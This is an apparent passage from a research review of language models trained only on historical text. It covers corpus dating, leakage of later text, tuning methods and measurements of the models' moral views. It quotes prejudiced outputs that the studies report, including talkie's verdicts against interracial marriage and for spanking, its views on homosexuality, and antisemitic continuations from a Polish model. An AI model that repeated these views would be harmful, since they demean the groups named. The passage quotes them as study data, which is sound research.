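Lüshi-1840 has a similar gap near its cutoff. Court chronicles dominate its text from the Qing dynasty (1644–1911), and they stop with the reign that ended in 1820 because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicle until 1856. Liu measured the share of six-character sequences in later year-by-year histories that also occur in the training text. It was 17% for events up to 1820, 10% for the 1830s and between 2% and 4% after the 1840s. On this measure, the model's coverage ends nearer to 1820 than to 1840.

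### How teams assemble and date the text

Work on English models starts from library scans that come with a year of publication. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus is Institutional Books, a digitised collection from Harvard's library. Luo and colleagues added British Library books, parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers, Old Bailey trial records and smaller collections of dialogues and pamphlets. They kept texts dated 1700 to 1913 and removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. They then built a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from this corpus so that its vocabulary would contain no modern words.

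Catalogue dates are often wrong or ambiguous. In a discussion between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), Göttlich explained that the Ranke team drops a document if its source lists the date as uncertain. If a document has several possible dates, the team uses the latest. This cautious rule excludes some genuinely old text to keep out newer text.

A search of the Internet Archive for Polish items dated 1800–1918 returned roughly 358,000, and the download, together with a library of transcribed literature, came to 298,102 files. Kocur also checked the text itself for words that should not occur before 1919. Some obvious candidates were unsuitable because they were already in use. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and newspapers of 1917 and 1918 discussed Bolsheviks and soviets. Kocur kept "Gestapo" and "kołchoz" (a Soviet collective farm) as test words.

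Dates inside the text were harder to use, because a newspaper from 1908 could mention a loan that would run until 1968, and software could misread 1289 as 1989, so Kocur combined them with spelling. Print after 1918 used the ending *-cja* where many older publications had *-cya*. Kocur excluded a document that mentioned two post-1918 years only if at least 80% of the relevant words had the newer spelling. In all, the checks removed 3,733 files (2.5% of the text), including 418 duplicates.

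Classical Chinese poses a different problem because the digital collections often give no dates. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century because Liang is also the name of a dynasty. The resulting corpus mostly ended in 1644 but contained twentieth-century material.

For the second attempt, Liu had a modern language model sort 9,643 books by period, using each book's title, catalogue path, length and first 160 characters. The model supplied only labels, so none of its own writing entered the corpus. Liu left out the 164 books it placed after 1840, the 245 it identified as modern critical editions and the 825 it could not date. Liu kept another 5,291 books, in the Buddhist and Daoist canons, without dating them individually.

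Liu's rule uses a text's date of composition, whereas the English corpora use its date of printing. A rule based on composition admits a Tang poem in a modern transcription, along with the punctuation that a twentieth-century editor added. A rule based on printing would exclude that edition but accept an 1890 reprint of a sermon from 1720. Neither rule gives a representative sample of what people thought in a given year.

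The content of the training text depends as much on what libraries kept and scanned as on the cutoff date. Four fifths of the Polish text comes from the Jagiellonian Digital Library in Kraków, and 94% of the Internet Archive documents are issues of periodicals. The Chinese corpus leans toward official history, commentaries on the classics and religious canons. If one of these models differs from a modern one on a moral question, the difference could come from who wrote the training text as well as when they wrote it.

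### A model for each recent year

Finance researchers use date restriction to avoid hindsight. If they want to test whether a language model could have predicted share prices in 2015 from that year's news, a model trained in 2024 might simply reproduce outcomes from its training text. They therefore train a series of models, each only on text available by its own cutoff date.

ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, two such families by He and colleagues, have yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. TiMaGPT, by Drinkall and colleagues, consists of twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, trained on old versions of Wikipedia pages and on news. DatedGPT, by Yan and colleagues, and the models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, by Kelly and colleagues, followed in 2026. Luo and colleagues describe the families by He, Yan and Kelly as using roughly 100 billion tokens per year, with up to 4 billion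 parameters. StoriesLM is trained on older newspapers, with cutoffs between 1900 and 1963, but its models are encoders, which represent text and are poorly suited to answering questions in prose.

These families have practical advantages as controls. Their text was digital from the start, so it contains no scanning errors, and its dates are more reliable. With a model for every year, a researcher could also see whether a value changes gradually or at a particular point.

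A corpus ending in 2000 already contains most of the moral arguments found in one ending in 2024, so the yearly models can't show whether a value needs modern text in general. They are better suited to narrower questions about recent text, such as the effect of chatbot transcripts. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so comparing models with cutoffs in 2021 and 2024, tuned the same way, would bear on janus's argument about the traces that earlier chatbots leave.

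### Old text on top of a modern model

Training a modern model further on old text is much cheaper than training a new one from scratch. For *ProgressGym* (2024), a testbed for studying moral progress, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues made nine models, one for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, by further training Meta's Llama 3 on text from that century. Even the thirteenth-century model therefore started from weights trained on modern web text. MonadGPT, a model for early modern texts, is also a fine-tuned modern model.

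Further training can make a model sound old without removing what it learned before. Göttlich and colleagues compare the problem to that of a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. Prompting alone is less effective. When Kocur gave two modern Polish base models a header that introduced an excerpt from a 1905 newspaper in the spelling of its day, the models still used the newer *-cja* ending in 97% and 98% of the relevant words. Four real passages from the period lowered those shares to 45% and 77%, and lowered the share for the largest of Kocur's own models to 3%.

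It can also be hard to tell the two kinds of model apart by their behaviour. Liu measured several models' surprise at Chinese court annals (how poorly they predict the text), relative to a modern model's. For Lüshi-1840, relative surprise was 1.39 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. The ratio was 1.20 for an early version of SikuGPT, which was a modern Chinese model trained further on an eighteenth-century imperial library. Its relative surprise began to rise with events of the 1820s, about where the rise for Lüshi-1840 sped up. A researcher who saw only the curve might mistake SikuGPT for a date-restricted model.

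ProgressGym and SikuGPT belong in the modern row of the two-by-two design, with an extra stage of training on old text. They can help answer whether that extra stage is enough to change a value, but they can't show that a value arises without modern text, because their models were trained on modern text first.

### Filling the two-by-two table

For the modern row, the table below lists only models matched to a date-restricted one in architecture and training compute.

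| | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted corpus | talkie, TypewriterLM, GPT-1900, TimeCapsuleLLM, Lüshi-1840, Wieszcz-XIX | talkie, TypewriterLM, GPT-1900, Mr. Chatterbox, Ranke-4B |
| Matched modern corpus | talkie's modern twin | Empty |

Only talkie covers three of the four combinations of training corpus and tuning. In May 2026, its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, offered the historical model with and without tuning, but the twin only as a base model. In September, Underwood and colleagues also tested the twin only as a base model. With these three models, a researcher can estimate the effect of the corpus before tuning and the effect of tuning on the historical model, but not the interaction between corpus and tuning or the main effect of either.

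The other projects have no matched modern model. Kocur compares the 107-million-parameter Polish model with papuGaPT2, a modern model of similar size, so size does not explain the differences between them. However, the two models also differ in design and training history.

Hla's GPT-1900, GPT-1905 and *GPT-1964* have the same architecture, but GPT-1964 was trained on books only up to 1922 and newspapers up to 1964. According to its model card, it is mostly useless because it writes everything in newspaper style. A difference between it and GPT-1900 could therefore come from the newspapers rather than the later cutoff date.

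Liu ran a better-controlled series with three models of 294 million parameters. The first was trained on the corpus up to 1840, the second on the same corpus plus later court records and books, which added 2.7% more text, and the third on the corpus up to 1644. The first two predicted the annals almost equally well in every decade up to the 1810s. From the 1820s, where the added records begin, the model without them did worse, by 7% at first and by 10% to 20% from the 1840s. Liu also trained the first model twice, and the two runs differed by no more than 3% in any decade, so chance variation is unlikely to explain the gap. The experiment tested knowledge of events, but the same design would work for values.

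Tuning adds a further complication, because it differs between models and sometimes targets opinions directly. For *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, Hla removed strong opinions, political positions and some moral judgments from the tuning data. If this version gave neutral answers to moral questions, they would be little evidence about nineteenth-century text.

Repeating talkie's tuning procedure on its twin could fill the empty cell, but it would produce different training text, because parts of the procedure used talkie's own answers and its conversations with Claude. As of May, talkie's makers had also not published their tuning data.

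Another team could instead train both talkie's base model and its twin on the same examples from TypewriterLM's tuning data, which Luo and colleagues have released and whose text is fixed. This would provide all four cells. The smaller set has about 1,000 examples, and the version of TypewriterLM tuned on it followed instructions significantly less well than tuned talkie. The larger set, with 287,860 examples, looks more promising because the version tuned on it did significantly worse than talkie on only one of four measures.

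## What date-restricted models say on moral and social questions

Researchers have rarely measured values in date-restricted models. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest comparison. It put twelve moral questions to talkie, which has a 1930 cutoff, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The study was designed to test how people today react to views from another time, so each question had to make sense both in 1930 and today.

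### Turning opinion polls into unfinished sentences

The team began with about 420 old survey wordings, including Gallup poll questions first asked between 1935 and 1969. It added 44 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions start in 1972. It chose these by grouping the survey's questions by subject and taking the one in each group on which public opinion had changed the most.

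The team dropped questions that depended on later events or asked for facts. For example, they rejected a question about whether smoking causes lung cancer, because a change in the answers would reflect medical knowledge rather than morality. The wording also had to leave the moral judgment to the model. A 1969 Gallup question asked whether it was wrong for a man and a woman to have sexual relations before marriage. The team turned it into an unfinished sentence that names the act and stops at the word "is".

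Forty-one questions passed this screening, and the team used twelve. Those twelve concern married women's paid work, women in high political office, contraception, abortion, premarital sex, same-sex relations, employing an openly homosexual teacher, interracial marriage, physical discipline of children, capital punishment, euthanasia and police permits for buying guns.

The twelve questions all cover contested topics, and the selection from the General Social Survey favoured questions on which opinion had changed a lot. None of the twelve is about lying or theft. They therefore can't show how often the two models would disagree about morality in general, and Yakura and colleagues warn against reading them that way.

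Each model completed each sentence in two steps. It first gave a one-word judgment. The researchers then put that word into a second prompt, and the model added a reason of at most twelve words. They had tried ending the sentence with "because", but talkie tended to repeat its judgment as its reason.

They ran this procedure 25 times per sentence at a temperature of 1.0, at which the model picks words in proportion to the probabilities it gives them. They also took one completion in which the model always chose its most probable word. They then picked one completion to represent each model on each sentence, requiring it to be coherent and not empty or circular. Among the completions that qualified, they preferred those that took the side the model took most often, in words that a participant today could understand and might guess. They did not select for any particular stance or edit the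 text.

A single completion still hides how divided the samples were. On euthanasia and the physical discipline of children, they fell on both sides.

The team handled GPT-5.5 differently because it often did not take a side. In 94 of 300 trial answers, it gave a verdict on the question instead of a position, so the team required it to choose one of two sides. A scoring rule with a neutral category, like the one Bhatia and colleagues used, could have counted many of those answers as neutral. The reported contrast is therefore between talkie and a modern model that had to choose a side.

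### Where the two models differed

Under these rules, talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. The paper does not identify the ten, and it prints three of talkie's completions but none of GPT-5.5's. One completion calls the death penalty for murder justifiable because no punishment could be too harsh for such a terrible crime. Another calls striking or spanking a misbehaving child "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". The third calls marriage between a man and a woman of different races "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

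These answers seem typical of their time, but the team's comparison with opinion polls gives only weak evidence that they are accurate. For the eight questions from Gallup, the team compared the side talkie took with the majority in the oldest available poll, and five matched. Random guessing would match at least five of eight about 36% of the time. The researchers also report five matches out of seven, leaving out abortion because the 1962 poll asked about specific cases and their sentence did not. Guessing would do at least that well about 23% of the time.

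A mismatch with Gallup's results is also hard to interpret. Gallup began polling in 1935, after talkie's cutoff, and some of the questions date from the 1960s. Opinion may have changed in between, or the people who wrote books and newspapers before 1931 may have differed from the people Gallup interviewed. talkie's answers also can't be assigned to a single decade. Underwood and colleagues found that it was only modestly good at imitating the style of a specified decade and tended to sound too modern for the nineteenth century. They suggest this is because its corpus probably contains more text from the later decades.

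The effects of pretraining and tuning are hard to separate here, mainly because talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in both pretraining corpus and tuning, as well as in size. It is also unclear which version of talkie supplied the verdicts, since one appendix describes the historical model as having no instruction tuning, while another describes the system participants used as instruction-tuned.

If the restricted model tested was the base model, it differs from the tuned modern model in both pretraining data and tuning. If it was the tuned version, its verdicts could come from either stage. Approval of spanking, for example, might come from the pretraining text or from one of the old etiquette manuals used in tuning. The modern Claude judge could also have pushed some answers in the other direction.

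### Four requirements for a valid comparison

Yakura and colleagues set out four conditions that an experiment with a date-restricted model should meet. They wrote the conditions for studies of human participants, but they apply equally to studies of the model's own values.

| Requirement | What researchers need to establish | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Historical grounding | Which texts the model learned from and where they came from | Readers take its output for what people of the time believed, although the surviving record is partial |
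| Temporal integrity | That the cutoff holds for the whole system in use, as well as for the base model | Later information enters through training data, prompts, search tools or safety filters |
| Interaction specification | What participants saw and how researchers chose it | The choice of prompts, questions and completions creates the contrast that the study reports |
| Comparative attribution | What the comparison model holds constant | Differences in style, ability or willingness to answer look like effects of the cutoff |

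Wording can easily affect a verdict. In the researchers' drafts, talkie treated a sentence beginning "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as being about childbirth, so any approval in its answer would have looked like approval of abortion. The researchers added the word "deliberately" to fix this.

On the fourth requirement, they concede that no available model differs from a date-restricted one only in its cutoff. They attribute their results to the combined differences between talkie and GPT-5.5, and they recommend a closer comparison with talkie's modern twin. Using the twin would remove some of these differences, but its web text differs from talkie's corpus in more than date.

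### What the participants' reactions measure

In the main experiment, Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its verdicts. At the start, both groups thought that people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. On a seven-point scale, this perceived gap shrank by 0.87 points among those who talked with talkie and by 0.08 points among those who talked with GPT-5.5. The difference between the groups was a little over half a standard deviation (d = 0.56). Talking with talkie therefore changed how people saw the past, but the experiment can't establish where talkie's answers came from.

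In the conversations, participants often challenged talkie because it endorsed equality in the abstract but made judgments about particular groups that were inconsistent with that. It may have learned both attitudes from its corpus, since many writers before 1931 praised equality while opposing marriage between races. However, talkie's tuning could also have made it more agreeable when a question was put in general terms.

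### Answers that change with the question

Informal tests point to the same problem. One user in an online discussion of AI alignment reported that talkie's answers about homosexuality changed with the wording of the question. When the questions were neutral, talkie said that gay people belonged in asylums rather than prisons and would undermine military discipline. When the questions were positive, it called homosexuality a harmless vice and objected to public displays of affection whatever the couple's sex. Another participant had also found that talkie's answers followed the sentiment of the question, and concluded that it had no stable moral preferences.

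That conclusion may go too far, because some of talkie's answers did not depend on the tone. In the first user's account, it opposed military service by gay people under both framings. Neither user reported a fixed set of prompts or a count of answers, and nobody asked the same questions of a similarly small modern model, which might be just as easily swayed by framing.

If the dependence on framing is real, it has at least two possible explanations. A sympathetic question may lead the model to draw on more sympathetic speakers in the pretraining text, or tuning for conversation may have taught the model to go along with the user. If the first explanation is right, talkie's base model should shift as much as the tuned one when it completes matched passages. If the second is right, most of the shift should appear only after tuning.

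Sample answers from Ranke-4B call for the same caution. A few answers can show that a model is able to produce a period view, but showing that it favours one takes repeated samples under several wordings. Göttlich and colleagues write that models trained only on period text reproduce the beliefs and normative judgments of their time more reliably, but they give no figures for this in their account of the project.

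### Prejudice in models without tuning

The Polish Wieszcz-XIX models provide cleaner evidence about pretraining because they have had no tuning. Kocur tested whether they produce prejudiced text when the prompt does not invite it. The prompts came from held-out documents that mention no national, ethnic or religious group. The 349-million-parameter model wrote 2,577 continuations, and a word list flagged the 320 (12.4%) that named such a group. For the 107-million-parameter model, the share was 12.8%.

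A continuation can name a group without being prejudiced against it, so Kocur read a random 32 of the flagged continuations from the larger model and checked them against a written definition of prejudice. Three of the 32 (9%) met it, but with so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. That range suggests that between 0.4% and 3% of all the continuations, including the many that name no group, contained prejudice.

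Kocur also tried five modern language models as judges on 301 continuations flagged by an earlier version of the word list. The highest rate of prejudice any judge found was 6.3 times the lowest. A study that scores historical values automatically with just one of these judges could therefore reach a very different result depending on which one it uses.

Prompts that name a subject can produce much more hostile text than neutral prompts do. The smaller model continued the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" with a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger model wrote in the style of a population study and invented its numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province three lines later. When Kocur used a neutral newspaper opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model continued with a birth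 notice.

These models learned only from the pretraining corpus, so that text was enough to produce the prejudice under those prompts. Models trained on modern web text might produce it too, since that text also contains antisemitism, but Kocur's counts cover only the historical models. The counts also don't show whether ordinary tuning would suppress such output.

In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) object to talkie's bigoted answers. According to the summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), they blame both a corpus dominated by white, male, elite voices and the makers' refusal to add guardrails in post-training. They therefore assume that tuning could reduce this prejudice. Testing their claim about both stages would require measuring the same prejudice before and after the guardrails were added.

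### Before and after tuning

The published comparisons of base and tuned date-restricted models measure things other than answers to moral and social questions. Underwood and colleagues scored talkie on knowledge, filling in missing text and period style, both before and after tuning. Luo and colleagues measured how well several models predict text from before and after their cutoffs, using bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

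Tuning did not make text from after the cutoff relatively easier for talkie or GPT-1900 to predict. The talkie base model scored 1.138 on text from before the cutoff and 1.605 on later text, a ratio of 1.41. Tuning made talkie worse at predicting both, with scores of 1.320 and 1.870, but the ratio was almost the same at 1.42. GPT-1900's ratio went from 1.40 to 1.42 after tuning.

Fine-tuning can change a model's stance on spanking without making it any better at predicting newspapers from 1950. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning largely set the stances of the modern models they studied. Tuning might have reversed several of talkie's verdicts in *Time Machine Experiments*, or left them much the same. Completing a sentence requires no chat training, so researchers could give versions of the twelve sentences to both releases of talkie and to the modern twin, and count how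 often each model takes either side.

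## How the present leaks into date-restricted models

Later text can slip into a corpus despite its cutoff, and whoever tunes the model afterwards can introduce modern facts, style or attitudes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), a paper on testing forecasting with past events, defines leakage as the difference between a model trained with the later text and an otherwise identical model trained without it. This definition fits both cases and does not require the later text to contain the test question word for word.

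### Later text in the corpus

Much of the later text appears in genuinely old works. Editors add introductions and footnotes to reprints, and libraries add stamps and the names of donors. Liu audited the corpus of Lüshi-1840 and found that one medical classic still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Luo and colleagues point out that TimeCapsuleLLM, whose texts end in 1875, still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

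The software that turns page scans into text can also add modern material. Recent systems, which use models trained on both images and text, read old pages more accurately than conventional software, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts that are not on the page. The researchers are building their own text-recognition system for historical documents because the errors of conventional software slow a model's learning.

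To catch misdated documents, Levine and colleagues built a classifier that flags anachronistic word sequences and used it to filter talkie's corpus, but it missed some. When someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what he had signed, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and three New Deal laws, with the wrong year for two of them. A well-read person in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, who was then governor of New York, but not the names of the laws. The 13-billion-parameter talkie can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

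Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to likely sources. The Harvard collection gives each work a main date. For a book this is the year of printing, but for a journal or annual report it can be the year the series began, so a volume from 1920 could pass a filter set at 1913. TypewriterLM answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic on November 27, 1918. Its corpus contains a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882, which dates the new republic's declaration to October 1918. An earlier version also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

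Catalogue dates also failed to exclude recent texts from the Polish corpus. Kocur found 13 scans from the Internet Archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright, and removed them before training. The date field had flagged none of them. A later check of the literary texts found 90 documents, or 0.04% of the corpus, that were certainly too recent, including eleven volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. The share rises to 0.38% if every work whose author or translator lived past 1918 counts as too recent.

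Searching for a filter's own target terms can't show how much it missed. After cleaning, the late names and phrases that Liu's rules targeted had almost vanished from the Chinese corpus, but this only confirmed that the rules had run. Liu then searched for different markers and found prefaces from the 1840s, colophons from 1914 and 1921, and at least four whole books that appear to date from after the cutoff. The rules covered the names of emperors' reigns only from 1851 onward, so they missed texts dated to the last ten years of the previous reign.

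### Testing for events the model should not know

Another approach is to test the model itself. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and called the set HISTORY-EVENT. One test measures how much each event surprises a model. The researchers introduce the event with a fixed phrase and score only its description and year:

bits per byte = − Σ ln P(token | preceding text) / ( ln 2 · number of bytes )

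The sum runs over the tokens of the description and year. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing by the length in bytes makes models with different tokenizers comparable. For example, if the sum for a 100-byte description is 83, the score is about 1.2.

If no text from after the cutoff leaked into the training data, events after the cutoff should score higher than earlier ones. TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.235 on events up to its cutoff and 1.604 on later ones. Scores for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern comparison model, stayed fairly flat across the decades.

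However, a rise in surprise doesn't rule out leakage. talkie's surprise rises after 1930 even though the model has learned about the New Deal. In a similar test, Liu scored a small model whose training text included the chronicle used for scoring. Its surprise, relative to a modern model's, was still 9% higher for events after 1840 than for those up to 1820.

Liu's matched models give some idea of how much later text such a curve can reveal. Adding 2.7% later text lowered the ratio of relative surprise after 1840 to that before 1820 from 1.33 to 1.16. The four late books in Lüshi-1840 make up 0.05% of its corpus, and Liu concludes that none of the tests on the model would detect the leftover material found in the audit. Nobody has measured how much leftover text a corpus must contain before later tuning can build on a value in it. If the threshold lies between 0.1% and 1%, as in the arithmetic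 experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, a corpus could contain enough modern text for tuning to build on without visibly changing the curve.

In the other test, the model reads a description of each event and has to explain the event and give its year. Luo and colleagues dropped the descriptions that contained a year, which left 2,148 questions, and then kept the 1,744 that Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite could answer. Gemini also graded the model's answers. To pass the strict criterion, an answer had to give the right year and add correct information beyond the description. The relaxed criterion did not require the year.

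| Model | Up to cutoff, strict | Up to cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the larger set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the smaller set | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
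| GPT-1900, tuned | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Leakage was at most 0.1% (one question) under the strict criterion and 0.9% under the relaxed one. Some answers that passed the relaxed criterion may not be leaks, because if a question mentions the death of someone who was already famous in 1930, a model could add correct details about that person's earlier life.

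### Why a weak model passes

A model that has learned few facts will pass a leakage test even if its corpus contains later text. TimeCapsuleLLM gave no strictly correct answers about events after its cutoff, but it also gave none about events before it, so its perfect leakage score is very weak evidence that its corpus is clean.

Suppose talkie's corpus contained leaked text on 51 of the 1,025 later events, or about 5%. If the base model recalled those as rarely as it recalls earlier events, 2.9% of the time, we would expect it to answer one or two correctly, and there would be about a 22% chance that it answered none. We would expect a model that recalled 34.5% to answer about 18. Leaked events probably appear in fewer documents than earlier ones, so the real test is weaker than this rough calculation suggests.

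The tuned talkie recalls enough for its 0.0% to count as evidence, but that result still missed a leak, because in a previous run of the test talkie correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933. Asking each question several times would catch more such leaks. A larger model may also reveal leaks that did not appear in a smaller one, and Luo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as these models grow.

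Göttlich and colleagues run a similar check while training Ranke-4B, to confirm that it learns facts from before the cutoff and not from after it. Kocur tests vocabulary instead of events. In matched sentences, the largest Polish model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words from the period. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap.

### Leaked values

All of these tests look for events or words. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could have missed social values from after 1913 that leaked into TypewriterLM. The Proust translations could have introduced such values undetected, because they deal at length with homosexuality but contain little that a list of modern words or a quiz about events would pick up. Attitudes can also come in with facts. For example, the earlier TypewriterLM also generated the claim that the Civil Rights Act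 had "expanded freedom of choice by eliminating barriers" to services and schools.

A modern-sounding opinion is weaker evidence of leakage than a modern fact. Nobody in 1913 could have known about a law passed in 1964, but some people did argue for racial equality, and a model could have learned the view from them. A single answer in favour of equality therefore doesn't prove leakage, but it would suggest leakage if the model gave such answers much more often than the view appears in its sources.

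To test for leaked values, researchers would need to estimate how often writers of the period took each side of the questions being tested, using dated texts kept out of training. They would then put those questions to the model many times, in several wordings, using the base model so that tuning could not explain the answers. They would also need to measure the test's sensitivity. Following Liu's approach, they could train matched models with later opinion writing added at 0.1%, 1% and 3%, and see how much it takes to change the answers.

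Underwood and colleagues suggest a related method for studying how manners changed. A researcher could take a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure the probability a model assigns to it when the prompt names different dates, countries or genres. They conclude that none of the models they tested is good enough yet to support such an experiment reliably.

### How talkie learned to chat

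The present can still leak in through the second route, tuning, even if the corpus is perfectly dated. Present-day people or chatbots usually write the answers used for tuning. Levine and colleagues avoided such answers because they would have taught talkie modern facts, a modern style and modern expectations of how an assistant should behave. They tuned it in three steps.

The developers of talkie first turned books with a regular structure into prompts and answers. These included an etiquette manual from 1859, a letter-writing manual from 1900, dictionaries, and collections of poems and fables. Supervised fine-tuning on these pairs taught talkie the form of a chat using old text. None of this material is modern, but it isn't morally neutral, since an etiquette manual contains rules for how to behave.

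Next, they generated prompts that asked talkie to summarise documents, answer requests for information and continue conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers for DPO. On a separate set of prompts, the judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

Finally, they had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with talkie and used the better ones for another round of supervised fine-tuning, so a modern model itself wrote part of the training text.

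Levine and colleagues say that feedback from a modern AI "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this kind of training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters answered in listicles, the numbered lists common on websites. The AI judge could have caused this without writing any lists itself, just by rating the ones talkie produced above its other answers, and it could have favoured a moral stance in the same way.

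Measurements of talkie's prose do not show a general shift toward the present. Underwood and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate when a text was published and compared its estimates with the date each prompt asked for. On average, the estimates were about 30 years later than the requested date for the base model and about 13 years later for the tuned model. Another classifier, which separates real historical prose from AI-generated text, gave the two models almost the same score. Tuning probably helped talkie follow the requested dates. Neither classifier was designed to detect changes in moral judgment.

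### Whether tuning taught talkie history

Tuning raised the share of earlier events that talkie could recall under the strict criterion from 2.9% to 34.5%. The tuning either helped talkie express what it had already learned from old text, which researchers call elicitation, or supplied knowledge from outside that text.

Most of the rise probably comes from eliciting facts the model had already learned. A base model may follow a question about a battle with another question, even if it has learned the answer. TypewriterLM's recall also rose about sevenfold, from 0.9% to 6.2%, although its tuning answers came from old sources. Claude can recall the history of the later twentieth century as well as the nineteenth, so if talkie had learned a lot of history from Claude, it would probably have picked up some later events too, unless the conversations avoided them. Its strict score for later events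 stayed at 0.0%.

Underwood and colleagues provide more evidence for elicitation. One of their tests compares the probabilities a model gives to a correct answer and to several wrong ones, without requiring it to write anything. On questions of knowledge and inference, the base talkie gave the correct answer the highest probability 44.0% of the time, and the tuned version only 25.1%. If tuning had added a lot of knowledge, the tuned version should have done better. Its lower score doesn't prove that talkie forgot anything, because it may partly reflect a change in the phrasings it gives high probability.

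When the two versions had to write their own answers to such questions, the base model scored 20.3 and the tuned model 22.6. That gain is far smaller than the one on HISTORY-EVENT, so tuning did not generally make talkie better at expressing its knowledge. The two tests differ in format and content, and the HISTORY-EVENT questions are more like ordinary chat requests.

Some of the rise could still come from facts in the conversations with Claude. Measuring recall after each of the three tuning steps would help settle this. If most of the gain appeared after tuning on the old manuals alone, modern knowledge could not explain it. Testing talkie's values after each step could also show whether its stances changed with the manuals, the judge or the conversations.

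### Tuning on old words

Developers can also remove whatever is tied to a date from ordinary modern tuning data. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to label every example and kept only those labelled timeless. Most examples passed, because the data consisted largely of formatting tasks, mathematics and code. The labelling prompt asked about facts that could become outdated. A modern answer about how to treat one's children may contain no such fact, so a filter like this could let it through.

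Luo and colleagues reject this kind of filtering because modern patterns of language remain in the text after it removes the facts. For TypewriterLM, they developed a method they call lexically grounded tuning.

1. They construct an answer from a passage written before 1914. Every word must occur in the passage or on a short list of function words, and every number must occur in the passage. A program discards answers that break the rule, with some allowance for changed word endings and scanning errors.
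2. A modern language model ranks the answers by quality and by whether they make sense on their own. The researchers keep the best 1,000.
3. Claude Opus writes a question to fit each answer, and human reviewers check the questions for modern knowledge and historical coherence.
4. The researchers add 30 longer dialogues. Half come from catechisms and from writers such as Lucian and Dickens, and half from British parliamentary debates of 1853–1864. This completes the smaller of the two tuning sets.
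5. For the larger set, they train TypewriterLM's own base model on the 1,000 pairs in reverse, so that it learns to write a question for a given answer. It then writes questions for a large collection of answers from old text. A modern model removes incoherent pairs, which leaves 287,860.

A modern model therefore still influences the result. It helps select the answers and writes the first 1,000 questions, from which TypewriterLM learns to write the rest. Controlling the vocabulary also doesn't fully control the opinions, because someone could make a modern argument for equality using only words that were in use in 1850. Copying whole replies, as the researchers did with the parliamentary speeches, is safer in this respect.

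Luo and colleagues limited the size of the smaller set partly to reduce drift from the pretrained model. But after 15 passes through that set, TypewriterLM's score on events up to the cutoff worsened from 1.235 to 1.958 bits per byte. After one pass through the larger set, the score was almost unchanged at 1.227.

Levine and colleagues hope to replace Claude with their own date-restricted base models as judges, so that the tuning involves no modern model. The judge would have to be good enough to recognise a helpful answer, and any text in its corpus from after the cutoff date could influence its choices. The judge would also reward the attitudes expressed in its sources, which is what a historical simulation requires.

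### Modern tuning as a treatment

Whether modern tuning is a problem depends on what the model is for. It is a problem if researchers want to simulate a person from 1930. Yakura and colleagues ask researchers to list every part of the system people use, say which parts write text and which only filter it, and test the complete system. Telling a model to stay in its period, or asking it whether it has, does not show that it has.

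An experiment on training stages can instead use modern tuning as the treatment, to test what a given tuning recipe does to a model that learned from old text. The recipe can then be as modern as the researcher likes, but the experiment needs a version of the same model without that tuning for comparison, as exists for talkie, TypewriterLM and GPT-1900.

A date-restricted judge would suit this experiment only if the restricted and modern models both used it, so that they received the same rewards.

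Later text in the corpus is a problem for both uses because it affects the untreated model too. Researchers could credit the old text with a modern value that came from a few misdated books. This kind of leakage is unlikely to explain a difference between the restricted and modern models, since modern text in the restricted corpus would normally make the two more alike.

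## Differences that come with an old corpus

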